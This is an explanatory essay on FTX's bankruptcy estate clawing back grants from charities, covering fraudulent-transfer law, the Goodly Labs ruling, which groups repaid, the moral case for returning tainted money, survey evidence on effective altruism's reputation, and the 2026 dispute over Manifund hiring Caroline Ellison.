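### Why good faith is not enough

Jones Day's *Imputation of Agent's Knowledge to Transferee in Bankruptcy Avoidance Litigation* (2024) explains that a recipient has a defence under section 548 only if it acted in good faith and gave the company value in return. The defence covers only the amount of that value. A firm that sold FTX $50,000 worth of computers for $50,000 can therefore keep the money, but a charity that accepted a $50,000 donation usually can't, however carefully it checked the donor.

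Value here means property, or the payment or securing of a debt. Any good a charity does by spending a grant on pandemic research does not count, because the donor's creditors cannot share in it. A charity that sold the donor something can keep part of the money. For example, if a company pays $100,000 to sponsor a conference and receives advertising and tickets worth $20,000, organisers who acted in good faith could keep $20,000 and might have to return the other $80,000.

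Charities might argue that any well-publicised gift gives the company value in return by improving its reputation. The argument is not absurd, since companies do pay for good publicity. But a charity would have to show how much the publicity was worth to the company, and a 'gift' that bought valuable publicity looks less like a gift. Even open payments for publicity can be challenged. Patel's companies had contracts to promote FTX, but the estate is suing them for fraudulent transfer, on the grounds that they did little of the work and charged FTX twelve times their usual price.

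A charity can't avoid repayment by showing that it has spent the money. If a court undoes a transfer, it can order the recipient to pay back the gift's value. A group that spent its whole FTX grant on salaries in 2022 might therefore have to close or repay the estate in 2026 with another donor's gift.

The law thus favours unpaid creditors over recipients of gifts, even when both are innocent. Whether a charity has a moral duty to repay is a separate question.

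### The exception for charitable donations

Some charitable gifts are exempt from the rule on constructive fraud. The U.S. Congress created the exemption in the Religious Liberty and Charitable Donation Protection Act of 1998, after bankruptcy trustees had sued churches to recover members' offerings. It protects a donation of up to 15% of the donor's gross income for that year. Larger donations are also protected if they are consistent with how the donor usually gives.

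A person with an income of $200,000 could therefore give $30,000 to a charity without exposing the charity to a claim for constructive fraud. A trader who had given away half of a large salary for ten years could probably rely on that record to protect a gift above the limit. Someone who first gave away half of their income just before going bankrupt would have a much weaker argument.

The exemption covers only donations from a "natural person", meaning a human being, so FTX's companies and its foundation could not use it. This limit fits the act's purpose, which was to protect individuals' religious and charitable giving. Proposals to change the law would have to address the objection that a company's owners could give away money owed to others.

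Gifts of cryptocurrency may not qualify for the exemption, even when an individual makes them. The exemption covers only cash and "financial instruments", a tax-law term that includes shares, debts and derivatives. Ether and Shiba Inu tokens don't clearly fit any of these categories. A donor who sells tokens and gives the cash avoids this uncertainty, but may owe capital gains tax on the sale.

The exemption also applies to claims under state law, so an estate cannot get around it through section 544. But it does not protect against a claim for actual fraud. Even if Bankman-Fried had given the money in his own name and then gone bankrupt himself, his estate could have tried to prove that he made the gifts to deceive creditors.

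### Money that has changed hands

Grants often pass through several organisations, and section 550 sets out which of them may have to repay the money. Once a court undoes a transfer, the estate can recover the money from the first recipient, anyone for whose benefit the company made the transfer, or later recipients, but it can collect the full amount only once.

A later recipient is safe if it gave value, acted in good faith and did not know that the transfer could be undone. Anyone who then receives the money from that recipient in good faith is also safe, even if they gave nothing for it. Suppose a company gives $1 million to a foundation, which passes it on to a research group, which uses some of it to pay a programmer. The programmer is safe because she worked for her pay. If she donates $5,000 of it to a food bank, the food bank is safe too, but the research group may still have to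 return the money it received.

The research group might argue that it gave the foundation value by promising to do particular work. The good-faith defence in section 548 requires the value to have gone to the bankrupt company, but the U.S. Code does not specify this for a later recipient. A grantee paid through an intermediary may therefore have a slightly better defence than one paid directly by the company, at least if a court accepts that a grant agreement is an exchange. This gives an estate a reason to treat the two steps as a single payment from the company to the grantee.

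### The November 2024 deadline

Under section 546 of the U.S. Bankruptcy Code, an estate normally has two years from the start of a bankruptcy to sue. If the court appoints a trustee during those two years, the estate has at least one year from that appointment. The right to sue also ends if the case closes. These deadlines are separate from the limits on how old a payment can be, such as section 548's limit of two years before the bankruptcy filing.

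The FTX estate's two-year deadline to sue fell on 11 November 2024, a Monday and a public holiday. The estate sued Goodly Labs and the prediction-market company Manifold Markets on the preceding Friday. Demand letters and negotiations do not extend the deadline, but a recipient can sign a tolling agreement that gives the estate more time to sue. Charities sometimes agree because the estate may otherwise sue immediately.

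Grantees who had neither been sued by the deadline nor signed such an agreement were therefore probably safe from new claims under US bankruptcy law, but lawsuits already filed could continue.

### The case against Goodly Labs

Goodly Labs, which the court described as a non-profit that works on AI, received $500,000 on 8 March 2022 and $185,000 on 17 October, less than four weeks before FTX filed for bankruptcy. The estate did not claim that either payment was a preference, so it made no difference that only the October payment fell within the 90 days before the filing. Both were made within two years of the filing, and the estate sued for actual and constructive fraud under section 548 and Delaware law. It also claimed unjust enrichment, a separate ground for recovering a benefit that the recipient has no good reason to keep.

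Goodly asked the court to dismiss the whole case. On such a motion, the judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would be enough for the plaintiff to win. On 27 February 2026, Chief Judge Karen Owens of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware let the fraudulent-transfer claims continue and dismissed the unjust-enrichment claim in her *Memorandum Order Regarding Defendant's Motion to Dismiss the Complaint*.

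Goodly mainly argued that the money had come from the FTX Foundation, by then renamed FTX Philanthropy, which had not gone bankrupt. An estate can recover only what belonged to a bankrupt company. The federal appeals court that covers Delaware had held in *NewStarcom* that a payment by a company outside the bankruptcy does not create this kind of liability.

Owens accepted the principle but thought the FTX complaint alleged facts that were missing in *NewStarcom*. According to the complaint, Bankman-Fried and his colleagues controlled both the companies and the foundation. Most of the foundation's money came from Alameda, which had mixed its own funds with customers' deposits, and the foundation stopped operating when the exchange collapsed. On each of the two dates, the money moved from the bankrupt companies through the foundation to Goodly in a single day. She concluded that if all this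 was true, the court could treat each payment as a transfer of the companies' own property.

She also thought the facts supported treating the foundation as the companies' alter ego, meaning it was separate from them only on paper. But she merely assumed that an estate may use this theory to recover money, because Goodly had reserved the right to dispute it. It is also unclear how the March payment reached Goodly. The trust, which took over the case from the companies in 2025, said the $500,000 had gone straight from a bankrupt company's account to Goodly, but Owens pointed out that other parts of the complaint contradicted this.

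The same-day transfers make this a relatively easy case for the trust. It would be much harder for the trust to argue that a foundation was just a channel for the company's funds if the foundation had received the money years earlier, mixed it with gifts from other donors and chosen its grantees independently. But many Future Fund grantees dealt with the same foundation as Goodly and would have had the same difficulty showing that it was independent.

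Goodly also argued that the complaint did not connect its two grants to the fraud at FTX. Owens had to find a connection because a company that commits fraud can also make ordinary payments unrelated to it. The complaint alleged that the donations improved the public image of Bankman-Fried and his circle. Owens reasoned that a good image helped to hide the missing deposits and attract investors, whose money could help the business grow. Bankman-Fried allegedly planned to use that growth to cover the shortfall.

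This reasoning could apply to almost any gift FTX made, since nearly every donation makes a donor look better. An investor is unlikely to have put money into FTX because it gave Goodly $185,000. Owens avoided this problem by considering the effect of all the donations together, which makes sense for a public campaign of giving but does little to explain why anybody approved one particular grant. She acknowledged that charitable gifts can have a legitimate business purpose but added that the complaint contained no facts suggesting one here. The trust had no reason to include facts that would help Goodly, which can present its own evidence at trial.

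For other charities, the ruling about whose money it was may matter more than the ruling about intent, because a claim for constructive fraud does not depend on intent. If the trust can prove that the payments came from insolvent companies and that Goodly gave nothing of equivalent value, it can win without showing that the grants were connected to hiding the fraud.

Owens did dismiss the claim for unjust enrichment, because the complaint contained no facts suggesting that Goodly knew about the fraud or had done anything wrong. Delaware courts usually require some wrongdoing or mistake for such a claim, or at least a recipient connected closely enough to the wrongdoer that it ought to give up the benefit. Owens gave the trust 30 days to ask permission to add more facts. The dismissal saves Goodly little for now, because the trust can still seek the full $685,000 through its other claims.

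The trust still has to prove its allegations, including that the companies were insolvent in March 2022, long before the public knew of any trouble. Owens did not decide that Goodly owes anything. The trust cannot rely on the presumption of insolvency used in preference cases, which covers only the 90 days before the bankruptcy filing and does not apply to fraudulent-transfer claims.

### The argument that creditors will be paid anyway

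FTX's estate has recovered so much that a charity might reasonably ask why it should return a grant if customers are being repaid without it.

Patel's companies made this argument in their own case. Section 550 lets an estate recover money only "for the benefit of the estate", and they argued that FTX's creditors would get everything they were owed. Their argument had some support in an earlier Delaware bankruptcy, *DSI Renal Holdings*, in which the court limited recoveries to what the estate needed to pay all accepted claims and its expenses.

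In its October 2025 order, the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware called the argument premature because the trust had only begun to pay creditors and its forecasts could change. Some creditors might be paid in full, but the trust expected others to get far less. The court did not rule out limiting the trust's recoveries later. If the trust needed only another $10 million and was still suing for $50 million, a defendant could ask the court to apply *DSI Renal*.

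This possibility gives charities some reason to wait, but they may face years of legal fees before the argument becomes available. A customer paid "in full" also gets only the November 2022 price, about $17,000 for one bitcoin, which is far less than a bitcoin sold for in later years.

Money from charities adds very little to the total. Law360's *FTX Trading Ltd*, a running digest of the case, puts the value of FTX's bankruptcy plan at about $16 billion. The $70 million recovered by May 2024 is less than half a percent of that. A repayment can use up a small charity's entire reserve while adding only a fraction of a cent for each dollar owed to creditors. Section 548 does not allow a court to excuse a charity on that ground, but the people running an estate can consider it when deciding whom to sue.

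### What charities have repaid

The $70 million figure comes from Robert Cleary, whom the bankruptcy court appointed in March 2024 to review the investigations into FTX. FTX's lawyers had given him a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations by the group. The lawyers had recovered money from just over 50 non-profits. Some charities had received more than one donation, but the lawyers had still recovered nothing from most of the donations by then.

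Effective Ventures made by far the largest known repayment. It consisted of two charities, one British and one American, that ran the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and several other projects. In December 2023 they announced that they had paid the estate $26,786,503, everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. If Cleary's total includes this payment, the payment makes up 38% of it, and the other charities repaid less than $900,000 each on average.

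Repaying 100% is unusual for a settlement, since the point of settling is often to pay less. But Effective Ventures had good reason to want the matter over, because donors may hesitate to support a charity if their gifts could end up with somebody else's creditors. The charity assured donors that all the settlement money had come originally from FTX, or from other donors who had agreed to this use.

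The Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of making AI systems safe, had received $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation. After FTX collapsed, the center said it intended to return the money and would set it aside until it knew how. Among charities outside the field, the Metropolitan Museum of Art agreed to return $550,000, and Stanford University said it would return gifts that the estate said totaled $5.5 million.

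The Center for AI Safety received $6.5 million between May and September 2022. In October 2023 the estate asked the bankruptcy court to order the center to hand over records about the money, saying the center had refused to provide them voluntarily. Such a request lets an estate investigate before deciding whether to sue, so it did not establish that the center owed anything.

The estate sued the Center for Applied Rationality, a Berkeley charity that teaches reasoning skills; Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong; and Lightcone Rose Garden, a related property company. Lightcone Infrastructure is not the Lightcone Foundation that holds the Future of Life Institute's reserves. PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024), a copy of the court docket, dates the suit to 13 May 2024. It also lists the FTX Foundation as a defendant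 and, among the plaintiffs, North Dimension, the Alameda company that had wired a grant to 1Day Sooner. In June 2024, the estate and the three Berkeley defendants agreed to allow more time for a reply.

The original complaint against Manifold sought $508,000, according to OffshoreAlert's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Manifold Markets Inc* (2024). In July 2025 the trust added Manifold for Charity, the non-profit behind the funding platform Manifund, to the case and raised its demand to at least $1,508,000. The case was still unresolved in mid-September 2026, according to Piancey's *Manifund hires Caroline Ellison while fighting FTX over $1.5M* (2026). It is separate from the dispute over Ross Rheingans-Yoo's $650,000 bonus, which he wanted to go to the same non-profit.

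The trust made these additions eight months after the deadline for new suits. Federal procedure sometimes lets a court treat an amended complaint as if the plaintiff had filed it on the original date. An added claim generally qualifies if it arises from the same events as the original complaint. To add a defendant, the plaintiff must usually also show that the new defendant knew, or should have known, that it would have been sued originally if not for a mistake. Two organisations with overlapping founders could have trouble claiming that one didn't know about a lawsuit against the other.

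| Charity or group | Sum in question | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Effective Ventures | $26,786,503 | Repaid in full under settlements announced in December 2023 |
| Alignment Research Center | $1.25 million | Said after FTX's collapse that it would return the money |
| Center for AI Safety | $6.5 million | Estate sought records in October 2023; no later outcome appears to be public |
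| Center for Applied Rationality and Lightcone Infrastructure | No figure on the docket | Sued in May 2024; parties extended the time for a reply in June 2024 |
| Goodly Labs | $685,000 | Fraudulent-transfer claims allowed to continue in February 2026 |
| Manifold Markets and Manifold for Charity | At least $1,508,000, up from $508,000 | Unresolved in September 2026 |

In July 2025 FTX agreed to drop six suits over $28.75 million in political donations, most of which had gone to groups aligned with the Republican Party, according to Law360. This doesn't show that political groups have a stronger defence than charities, because an estate may drop a suit after reaching a settlement or because the defendant has no money left, as is often the case for political groups after an election.

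Clawbacks can also confuse people who gave their own money through FTX. A former customer claimed nearly $700,000 from the FTX estate over funds donated to the exchange's charity. A judge rejected the claim in August 2025 because the customer had not shown that the estate later clawed those funds back.

### Why most small grantees were left alone

FTX's lawyers began with the largest donations. Sullivan & Cromwell handled these, then worked with a Delaware firm, Landis Rath & Cobb, on smaller ones. They concluded that pursuing the smallest would probably cost more than it recovered. Cleary's report does not give the cutoff. Many people who had received less than $50,000 still got letters asking for the money back, since a letter costs almost nothing to send.

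Filing a lawsuit is also cheap, but lawyers' time costs far more. The estate paid a $350 fee to sue the Center for Applied Rationality and Lightcone. Suppose an estate has a 70% chance of winning back a $20,000 grant and would spend $30,000 on the case. It would recover $14,000 on average, for an expected loss of $16,000. If the grant were $1 million and the case cost $200,000, the same chance of winning would give an expected profit of $500,000.

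If the charity has a 70% chance of losing $1 million and would spend $200,000 on its defence, fighting the case would cost it $900,000 on average. It should be willing to settle for anything less than that, and perhaps for more if the uncertainty makes it hard to raise money. This helps explain how the estate could collect $70 million without suing. The charities that paid may have expected to lose, but some also wanted to return the money or to be able to plan ahead.

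Recovering every dollar of the Future Fund's smallest awards would have made little difference to creditors, but a demand for $30,000 could ruin an individual who had used a grant to pay rent while studying. Such a person had no legal exemption and was probably safe only because a lawsuit wasn't worth the expense.

Grantees outside the United States may have had to wait longer to be sure they could keep their grants, because an estate could try to sue under the law of the recipient's own country, where the time limit may be different. One grantee in New Zealand thought he would not be completely certain until a six-year limit there ran out, which would be 2028 for a 2022 grant. He was not very worried, because the estate would have had to hire New Zealand lawyers to recover a small sum.

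## Keeping money that came from fraud, and the cost to reputation

Most of the people and charities that took money from FTX never faced a lawsuit, so they had to decide for themselves whether they should return it. The case for returning it was strong while customers were waiting for their deposits and the charity still had the money. It was weaker for charities that had already spent the money. It has weakened further since July 2026, when FTX's estate brought most customers' total repayments to slightly more than their accounts were worth when the exchange failed. The damage to effective altruism's reputation is harder to measure. Most Americans have still never heard of the movement, but many of its members lost trust in its leaders.

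### Three complaints about tainted money

Tainted money is a gift from a wrongful source, whether or not the recipient knew. In *When tainted money should fund public goods*, Rahwan and Leuker surveyed 52 professional fundraisers. Half had dealt with a tainted donor, but only about a third worked somewhere with a policy on tainted money.

People who object to a charity taking tainted money may mean that the money belongs to somebody else, that accepting it makes the charity complicit in the wrong, or that the gift makes a bad person look good. Each objection calls for a different remedy. In 1846 Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, toured Britain demanding that the Free Church of Scotland "send back the money" it had accepted from American slaveholders. He argued that the gifts had made the church responsible for slavery. Saunders-Hastings, in *Send Back the Bloodstained Money*,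 reads his central point as being that gifts distort the recipient's political judgement. Douglass wanted the money returned to the slaveholders, although they had no right to it either, which makes sense as a remedy for complicity but not for theft. In the FTX case, by contrast, hardly anyone thought that charities should return their grants to Sam Bankman-Fried, and the people who wanted repayment wanted it for his customers.

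Complicity depends on what the recipient knew or should have known. A student who accepted a Future Fund grant in early 2022 had no particular reason to suspect fraud. Leaders of the movement who had heard complaints about Bankman-Fried had more reason to be suspicious.

The objection that a gift can improve the donor's reputation applies even when nobody can identify a victim. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig has suggested that an institution which takes money made by wrongdoing should at least keep the gift anonymous, so that the donor cannot use it to improve his reputation. Bankman-Fried gave publicly, and people he funded spoke up for him. In March 2022 William MacAskill, by then on the Future Fund's staff, texted Elon Musk to suggest that Bankman-Fried might help him buy Twitter. Musk asked whether MacAskill vouched for him, and MacAskill replied, "Very much so!" The messages became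 public that autumn in the lawsuit over the purchase.

Rahwan and Leuker also ran online experiments in which about 4,600 members of the American public and 694 fundraisers read about a proposed donation and said whether an institution should accept it. Both groups tended to reject donations from convicted criminals and accept them from people whose businesses were merely controversial. Anonymity made little difference. Surprisingly, fundraisers were warier of large tainted gifts than of small ones, even though a large gift can do more good. But these hypothetical donors all had known records when they offered the money, whereas FTX's grantees learned of the fraud after accepting the money, and often after spending it.

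### The argument for giving the money back

The argument for repayment is short:

1. FTX took money from its customers without their permission and gave some of it to charities.
2. Someone who receives another person's money as a gift has no moral right to keep it, even if they knew nothing about the theft.
3. So the charities should give the money back to the customers.

A charity could dispute the first premise by arguing that FTX mixed customers' deposits with other money, so nobody can tell whether the charity's grant came from those deposits. This matters little if FTX was already insolvent when it made the grant, because customers bore the cost whichever money paid for it.

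The second premise is easy to accept for ordinary objects. If a friend gives you a bicycle that turns out to be stolen, you should return it, because the owner paid for it and you didn't. Unterreiner's *The Paradox of the Benefiting Samaritan* suggests that the duty to give up the benefits of an injustice may be weaker for someone who opposes the injustice than for someone who meant to profit from it. That would help nearly all of FTX's grantees. But the distinction seems more convincing for deciding how much to blame the recipient than for deciding who should have the bicycle, because the owner's loss is the same whatever the recipient thinks about theft.

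A charity's duty to return stolen money may also depend on whether the owners can be found. Rabbi David Wolpe, in a discussion published by Sapir, thought that a charity should return the money if doing so can help restore it to the owners. If restoration is impossible, he would not require a charity that saves lives to give the money up. The political philosopher Rob Reich is stricter. In Quartz's *Is it ever OK to take donations from people like Jeffrey Epstein?*, he said that reparations are necessary where the money itself is tainted, and that charities should refuse it unless their work addresses the original harm. Neither exception covers FTX well, because the bankruptcy court had a list of customers and a process for paying them, and research on pandemics or AI does not specifically help people who lost their savings on an exchange.

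A charity's directors also have a duty to spend its money on its purposes, so they cannot simply give it to other people, however deserving. In England, trustees generally need official permission to make a payment they feel only morally obliged to make. Directors therefore have good reason to take legal advice before repaying a donation. In most cases, though, these rules did not justify keeping FTX's money, because a charity facing a possible clawback also had a legal reason to repay.

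### Money still in the bank

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had the simplest case. After FTX collapsed, ARC wrote in *Funding from FTX* that its $1.25 million grant belonged "morally (if not legally)" to FTX's customers or creditors. ARC called the decision particularly straightforward because it still had most of the money and other supporters would happily replace it. It thought the question was more complex for a group that had already spent its grant, especially on a project it would not otherwise have started, and that had worse prospects of raising more.

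ARC added that it might change its mind if customers were unexpectedly repaid in full. In 2024 it returned the grant to the estate, less legal and administrative expenses. The court confirmed the plan to repay customers that year, so ARC could perhaps have kept the grant under its own exception. But full repayment was still only a forecast, and customers had received nothing under the plan by the end of the year.

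### Money already spent

Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong, had received about $4 million. Its head, Oliver Habryka, wrote on the EA Forum that it had spent nearly all of this by the time FTX failed, mostly on shared offices, LessWrong and a related forum for AI researchers. The estate was also demanding a $1 million deposit that FTX had paid on a property, but Habryka said that Lightcone had never owned that money and that a title company still held it. After paying for work it had already contracted, Lightcone ran out of money in early 2023 and was in debt until about the third quarter.

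Habryka said he would probably have returned the money if he could have. He asked his two biggest funders for money to give FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy declined, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave Lightcone barely enough to cover its existing debts. Lightcone then offered the estate about $700,000, apparently out of $900,000 in cash and other assets. The estate rejected the offer without making a counteroffer.

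A commenter pointed out that this was about 17.5 cents on the dollar. He was reluctant to support any legal reform that would leave victims with nothing, because a charity that spends a gift at least gets some value for its cause. He also noted that all the transfers took place within about seven months in 2022.

On one view, a charity in this position owes customers the amount by which the gift left it better off. Suppose it received $1 million and has $100,000 left. It spent $600,000 on a new project that it would not otherwise have started and $300,000 on rent and salaries that it would have paid anyway. It owes $400,000, because it still has $100,000 and the gift saved it from spending $300,000 of its own money. English and American courts use a similar idea, called change of position, when somebody receives money by mistake and spends it in good faith. Bankruptcy law is harsher and can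 require the charity to repay the full $1 million.

This test supports part of Lightcone's reply. FTX's money let Lightcone do more than it could otherwise have afforded, and repaying all $4 million would have meant asking other donors, who had done nothing wrong, to compensate FTX's customers. But LessWrong existed before FTX funded it, so some of the money probably paid for things Lightcone would have funded some other way. The fair figure could be well above $700,000 or somewhat below it, and outsiders can't calculate it without the accounts.

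Effective Ventures repaid everything, which is more than this test requires, but few charities have other donors who would agree to help with that.

Habryka also admitted that he had ignored some of the estate's messages in 2023 because every lawyer he interviewed had told him to wait. He came to think the advice was "kind of a mistake" and that following a lawyer's advice is generally a bad excuse for immoral behaviour. A charity that cannot repay the money can still answer letters and explain where it went.

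### When the victims have been repaid

FTX (2026) announced a fifth distribution to creditors, of about $900 million, for 31 July 2026. Unchained's *FTX to send roughly $900 million to creditors in fifth distribution* gives the cumulative payments for each class of accepted claim:

| Type of claim | Paid so far, as a share of the accepted claim |
|---|---|
| Customers of the main international exchange | 105% |
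| Customers of the US exchange | 105% |
| General unsecured debts and loans of digital assets | 103% |
| Smallest claims, which the estate calls "convenience" claims | 120% |

Not every customer has been paid. According to EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried’s $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026), the estate pays only people whose claims it has accepted and who have passed identity checks, and some claims were still in dispute in October.

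The percentages also depend on the court's decision to value each claim in dollars at November 2022 prices, close to the bottom of the market. Someone with one bitcoin on the exchange has now received a little under $18,000, which would buy less than a third of a bitcoin even at its lowest price in the year to August 2026. A customer who had kept dollars on the exchange did much better, but after waiting years received only an extra 5%, about what US Treasury bills paid in 2023 alone.

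Whether customers have been made whole depends on what FTX took from them. If it took a sum of money, they have it back with a little interest, but if it took bitcoins, most of the loss remains. Counting the loss in bitcoins is closer to what customers thought they had, since FTX told them it was holding their coins. The court had practical reasons to value claims in dollars, since it had to compare thousands of different claims on a single date and the estate did not have enough coins to return. Those reasons justify how the remaining assets were divided, but they don't show that every customer has recovered what they lost.

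Repaying FTX's customers has changed the moral argument for returning grants. Money that a charity returned in 2023 might have gone to a customer who had lost nearly everything, whereas money returned now mostly adds to customers' interest. The plan allows interest of up to 9% a year, and repayment of 105% falls far short of that, so the money would still reach people with a reasonable claim to it. A charity that has kept an FTX grant untouched since 2022 should probably return it. If a charity spent its grant years ago, repaying now would mean taking money from its current work to add to that interest. This is much harder to defend as a moral duty, although the estate can still sue the charity.

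### What leaders had heard about Bankman-Fried

The more serious moral criticism concerns a few people who had known Bankman-Fried for years. In March 2023, Charlotte Alter reported in *Time* that leaders of effective altruism had heard warnings about him by 2019. Several managers and staff had left Alameda, his trading firm, in 2018 after a dispute with him. According to Alter's sources, MacAskill and Nick Beckstead, who later ran the Future Fund, repeatedly heard that he was untrustworthy, had lied, and refused to follow standard business practices. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy had also heard complaints.

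Soon after the collapse, the blogger Scott Alexander pointed to reports that leaders had discussed concerns about Alameda in 2018. He also noted that a former FTX employee doubted one published account of what those concerns were. His remarks appear in *Center For Effective Altruism*, a wiki page on the movement.

None of the former Alameda employees who spoke to *Time* claimed to have foreseen a fraud on this scale, and one said there had been no "smoking gun". MacAskill and the others could therefore say they had heard one side of a bitter quarrel at a start-up that later became very successful. Professional investors, including the venture capital firm Sequoia, also put hundreds of millions of dollars into FTX without noticing the fraud.

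The strength of this defence depends on what the leaders did with the information. Accepting a donation from a man with a reputation for poor record-keeping is not very blameworthy. Taking a job running his foundation or vouching for him to one of the richest people in the world calls for more care. The comparison with investors is weaker than it looks, because the investors may never have heard the complaints from 2018.

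Effective Ventures, the pair of charities that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, hired the American law firm Mintz to investigate. In December 2023 the charities announced that Mintz, after dozens of interviews and a review of tens of thousands of messages and documents, had found no evidence that any of Effective Ventures' staff, trustees or project leaders had known about the fraud.

Effective Ventures did not publish the report, and critics thought Mintz had answered a narrow question. They wanted to know who had heard the earlier warnings, what those people did about them, and why the movement kept promoting Bankman-Fried. Few people had accused the charity's staff of knowing that customers' deposits were missing. Rebecca Kagan, who had resigned from the board of the American charity, wrote in April 2024 that some leaders had ignored warning signs and shown little interest in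 an investigation afterwards. The inquiry also did not cover the Future Fund or Open Philanthropy as organisations.

Effective Ventures had a reason to say little while FTX's creditors had a claim against it, because a published list of its own mistakes could have been used in court. The settlement in late 2023 removed much of that reason. After that, a fuller account would have helped the movement more than repeating that nobody knew about the crime, because readers who trusted the movement's leaders already believed that.

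### What the surveys show

*How has FTX’s collapse affected public perception of EA?*, a summary posted in June 2023, drew on surveys by the research group Rethink Priorities before and after the collapse. Most respondents had never come across effective altruism. Of the 233 who had, only 18 mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when asked what it meant or where they had first heard of it. (Another copy of the post gives 13.)

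Among respondents who had heard of the movement, 6% to 8% made this connection. The post's figure of 1.1% makes the connection sound negligible because it covers all respondents, including those who had never heard of the movement. The 6% to 8% is a minimum, because a person can know about a scandal without mentioning it in an answer about something else.

People who had heard of effective altruism still tended to like it. Those who also knew about FTX liked it much less than those who did not, by 1.5 standard deviations (Cohen's *d* = −1.5). If both groups' answers follow a bell curve, the average person who knew about FTX was less favourable than about 93% of those who did not. However, the estimate was highly uncertain, and people who follow financial scandals may already have been more sceptical of rich donors.

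Public awareness of effective altruism hardly changed. YouGov polling had suggested that about one American in five knew of the movement. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* reports that the figure was only 3% (with a margin from 1.7% to 4.4%) after Rethink Priorities checked whether people had really heard of it, and about 1% after a stricter check. These results were similar to Rethink Priorities' polling in May 2022. At 3%, a survey of a thousand adults might include only thirty who could have changed their minds about the movement.

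The damage was clearer inside the movement. Sleegers and Moss (*FTX Community Response Survey Results*, 2023) surveyed effective altruists in the weeks after the collapse and found that satisfaction with the community had dropped by between half a point and one point on a ten-point scale. More than 30% said they had substantially lost trust in the community's public figures or leaders, though most still trusted its organisations.

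Satisfaction then fell a little further, from 6.99 at the end of 2022 to 6.77 in December 2023 and January 2024, according to *Updates on Community Health Survey Results* (Moss, Jamie E and Sleegers, 2024). If answers had a standard deviation of about two points, that is a small effect, with a *d* of roughly −0.1. The fall can't be blamed on FTX alone, because the movement had other scandals in 2023, including reports of sexual harassment. People who had left in disgust were less likely to fill in the survey, so the true fall was probably larger.

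Figures on donations and recruitment are harder to interpret. Share and cryptocurrency prices fell in the same year, which reduced what donors could give. Publicity for MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* had brought in many newcomers in August 2022, just before the collapse, so recruitment was likely to decline somewhat anyway. FTX had also paid for part of the movement's earlier growth. Open Philanthropy, the largest remaining donor, gave away more in 2023 than in 2021, so it had not lost interest, but its giving is weak evidence about people who give $500 a year.

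By late 2026 the movement's leaders thought it was recovering. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), an AFP news agency article, quotes Zachary Robinson, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, as saying "we're on an up right now". He pointed to attendance at an October conference in New York, but the article gives no attendance figures.

### The dispute over hiring Caroline Ellison

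On 11 September 2026 the funding platform Manifund announced that it had hired Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda, pleaded guilty to fraud, testified against Bankman-Fried and served time in prison. She had begun a work trial on 13 July and become a full-time employee on 10 August, according to *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund* (Chen and Carol, 2026). The co-author "Carol" is Ellison, who had been publishing and helping users under that name for two months.

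Austin Chen, who runs Manifund, gave several reasons. He believed in redemption, and Ellison had admitted her crimes and helped FTX's creditors recover money. He felt indebted to the Future Fund, which had provided seed money for his earlier company, Manifold. Ellison was also good at the job, and had built a tool that found several wrongly recorded transactions in Manifund's database, worth five or six figures. Chen had lost money himself as an FTX customer.

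Many readers were appalled. One wrote that the decision would damage all sorts of organisations connected with effective altruism. Another thought that most of Chen's reasons were personal, and that a tool for catching bad transactions was the least one should expect from anyone in the role. He asked whether Manifund had advertised the job or considered other candidates.

Robinson, who had taken over the American half of Effective Ventures during the FTX crisis, replied for the Centre for Effective Altruism. He said that the people who trusted Ellison and her colleagues had lost tens of millions of dollars and years of work. He believed in second chances, but thought a community she had harmed should not extend its trust so quickly, especially for a job involving finance and philanthropy. A recent conviction for financial fraud would disqualify anyone from a finance role at his own organisation.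 He said the centre would not give Manifund a platform at its events, such as a recruiting booth, for the foreseeable future.

According to Toon (2026), in *FTX and Alameda Research still causing the effective altruists problems*, Chen wrote the day after the announcement that the affair might be "lights out for Manifund". Manifund didn't close immediately, and was still updating its bulletin for grant seekers on 1 November. There are no public figures on how many donors left.

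There is a good case for employing Ellison somewhere, since she had served her sentence and a society that wants former prisoners to live honestly has to let them work. Letting her handle other people's charitable money less than a year after she left prison is much harder to justify, particularly at an organisation that FTX's estate was suing. Chen could reply that Manifund's code and financial records are public, so users can check Ellison's work, and that this is a better safeguard than most charities offer.

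The false name is the hardest part to defend. Ellison said she had not wanted a public announcement if Manifund might let her go after a month. That explains using the name during the trial period, but not during the following month, when she already had the job. Chen apologised for what he called a "minor deception" but still endorsed it. Users who wrote to "Carol" might have objected if they had known they were dealing with a convicted fraudster.

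Robinson also complained that Chen and Ellison had decided alone, though much of the harm would fall on other organisations. The same problem arose with Bankman-Fried, whose reputation became tied to the movement's without any vote. The movement responded faster this time. Complaints about Alameda in 2018 stayed mostly private, but in 2026 the movement's best-known organisation publicly criticised another by name. But Ellison's crimes were already famous, which made the risk easy to see, so the affair shows little about whether the movement would notice an unknown fraudster sooner.

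### The wider case against the movement

Before FTX failed, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that the study of existential risk relied too heavily on one contested set of ideas, which they called the techno-utopian approach, and that a small, unrepresentative group had too much influence over the field. They wanted more varied methods and more democratic ways of deciding which risks to take. Cremer said that some colleagues had discouraged them from publishing, partly because they feared upsetting funders. She later wrote that she had proposed reforms to MacAskill in early 2022, including protection for whistleblowers and closer scrutiny of where donations came from.

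Whistleblower protection might have helped the people who left Alameda make their complaints public. Democratic control of grants seems less relevant to the fraud, since members voting on how to spend Bankman-Fried's money would have known even less about FTX's accounts than its investors did. Cremer and Kemp's argument applies more directly to the earlier problem that a few donors decide which ideas get funding. Critics who depend on those donors have a reason to keep quiet whether or not the money came from fraud.

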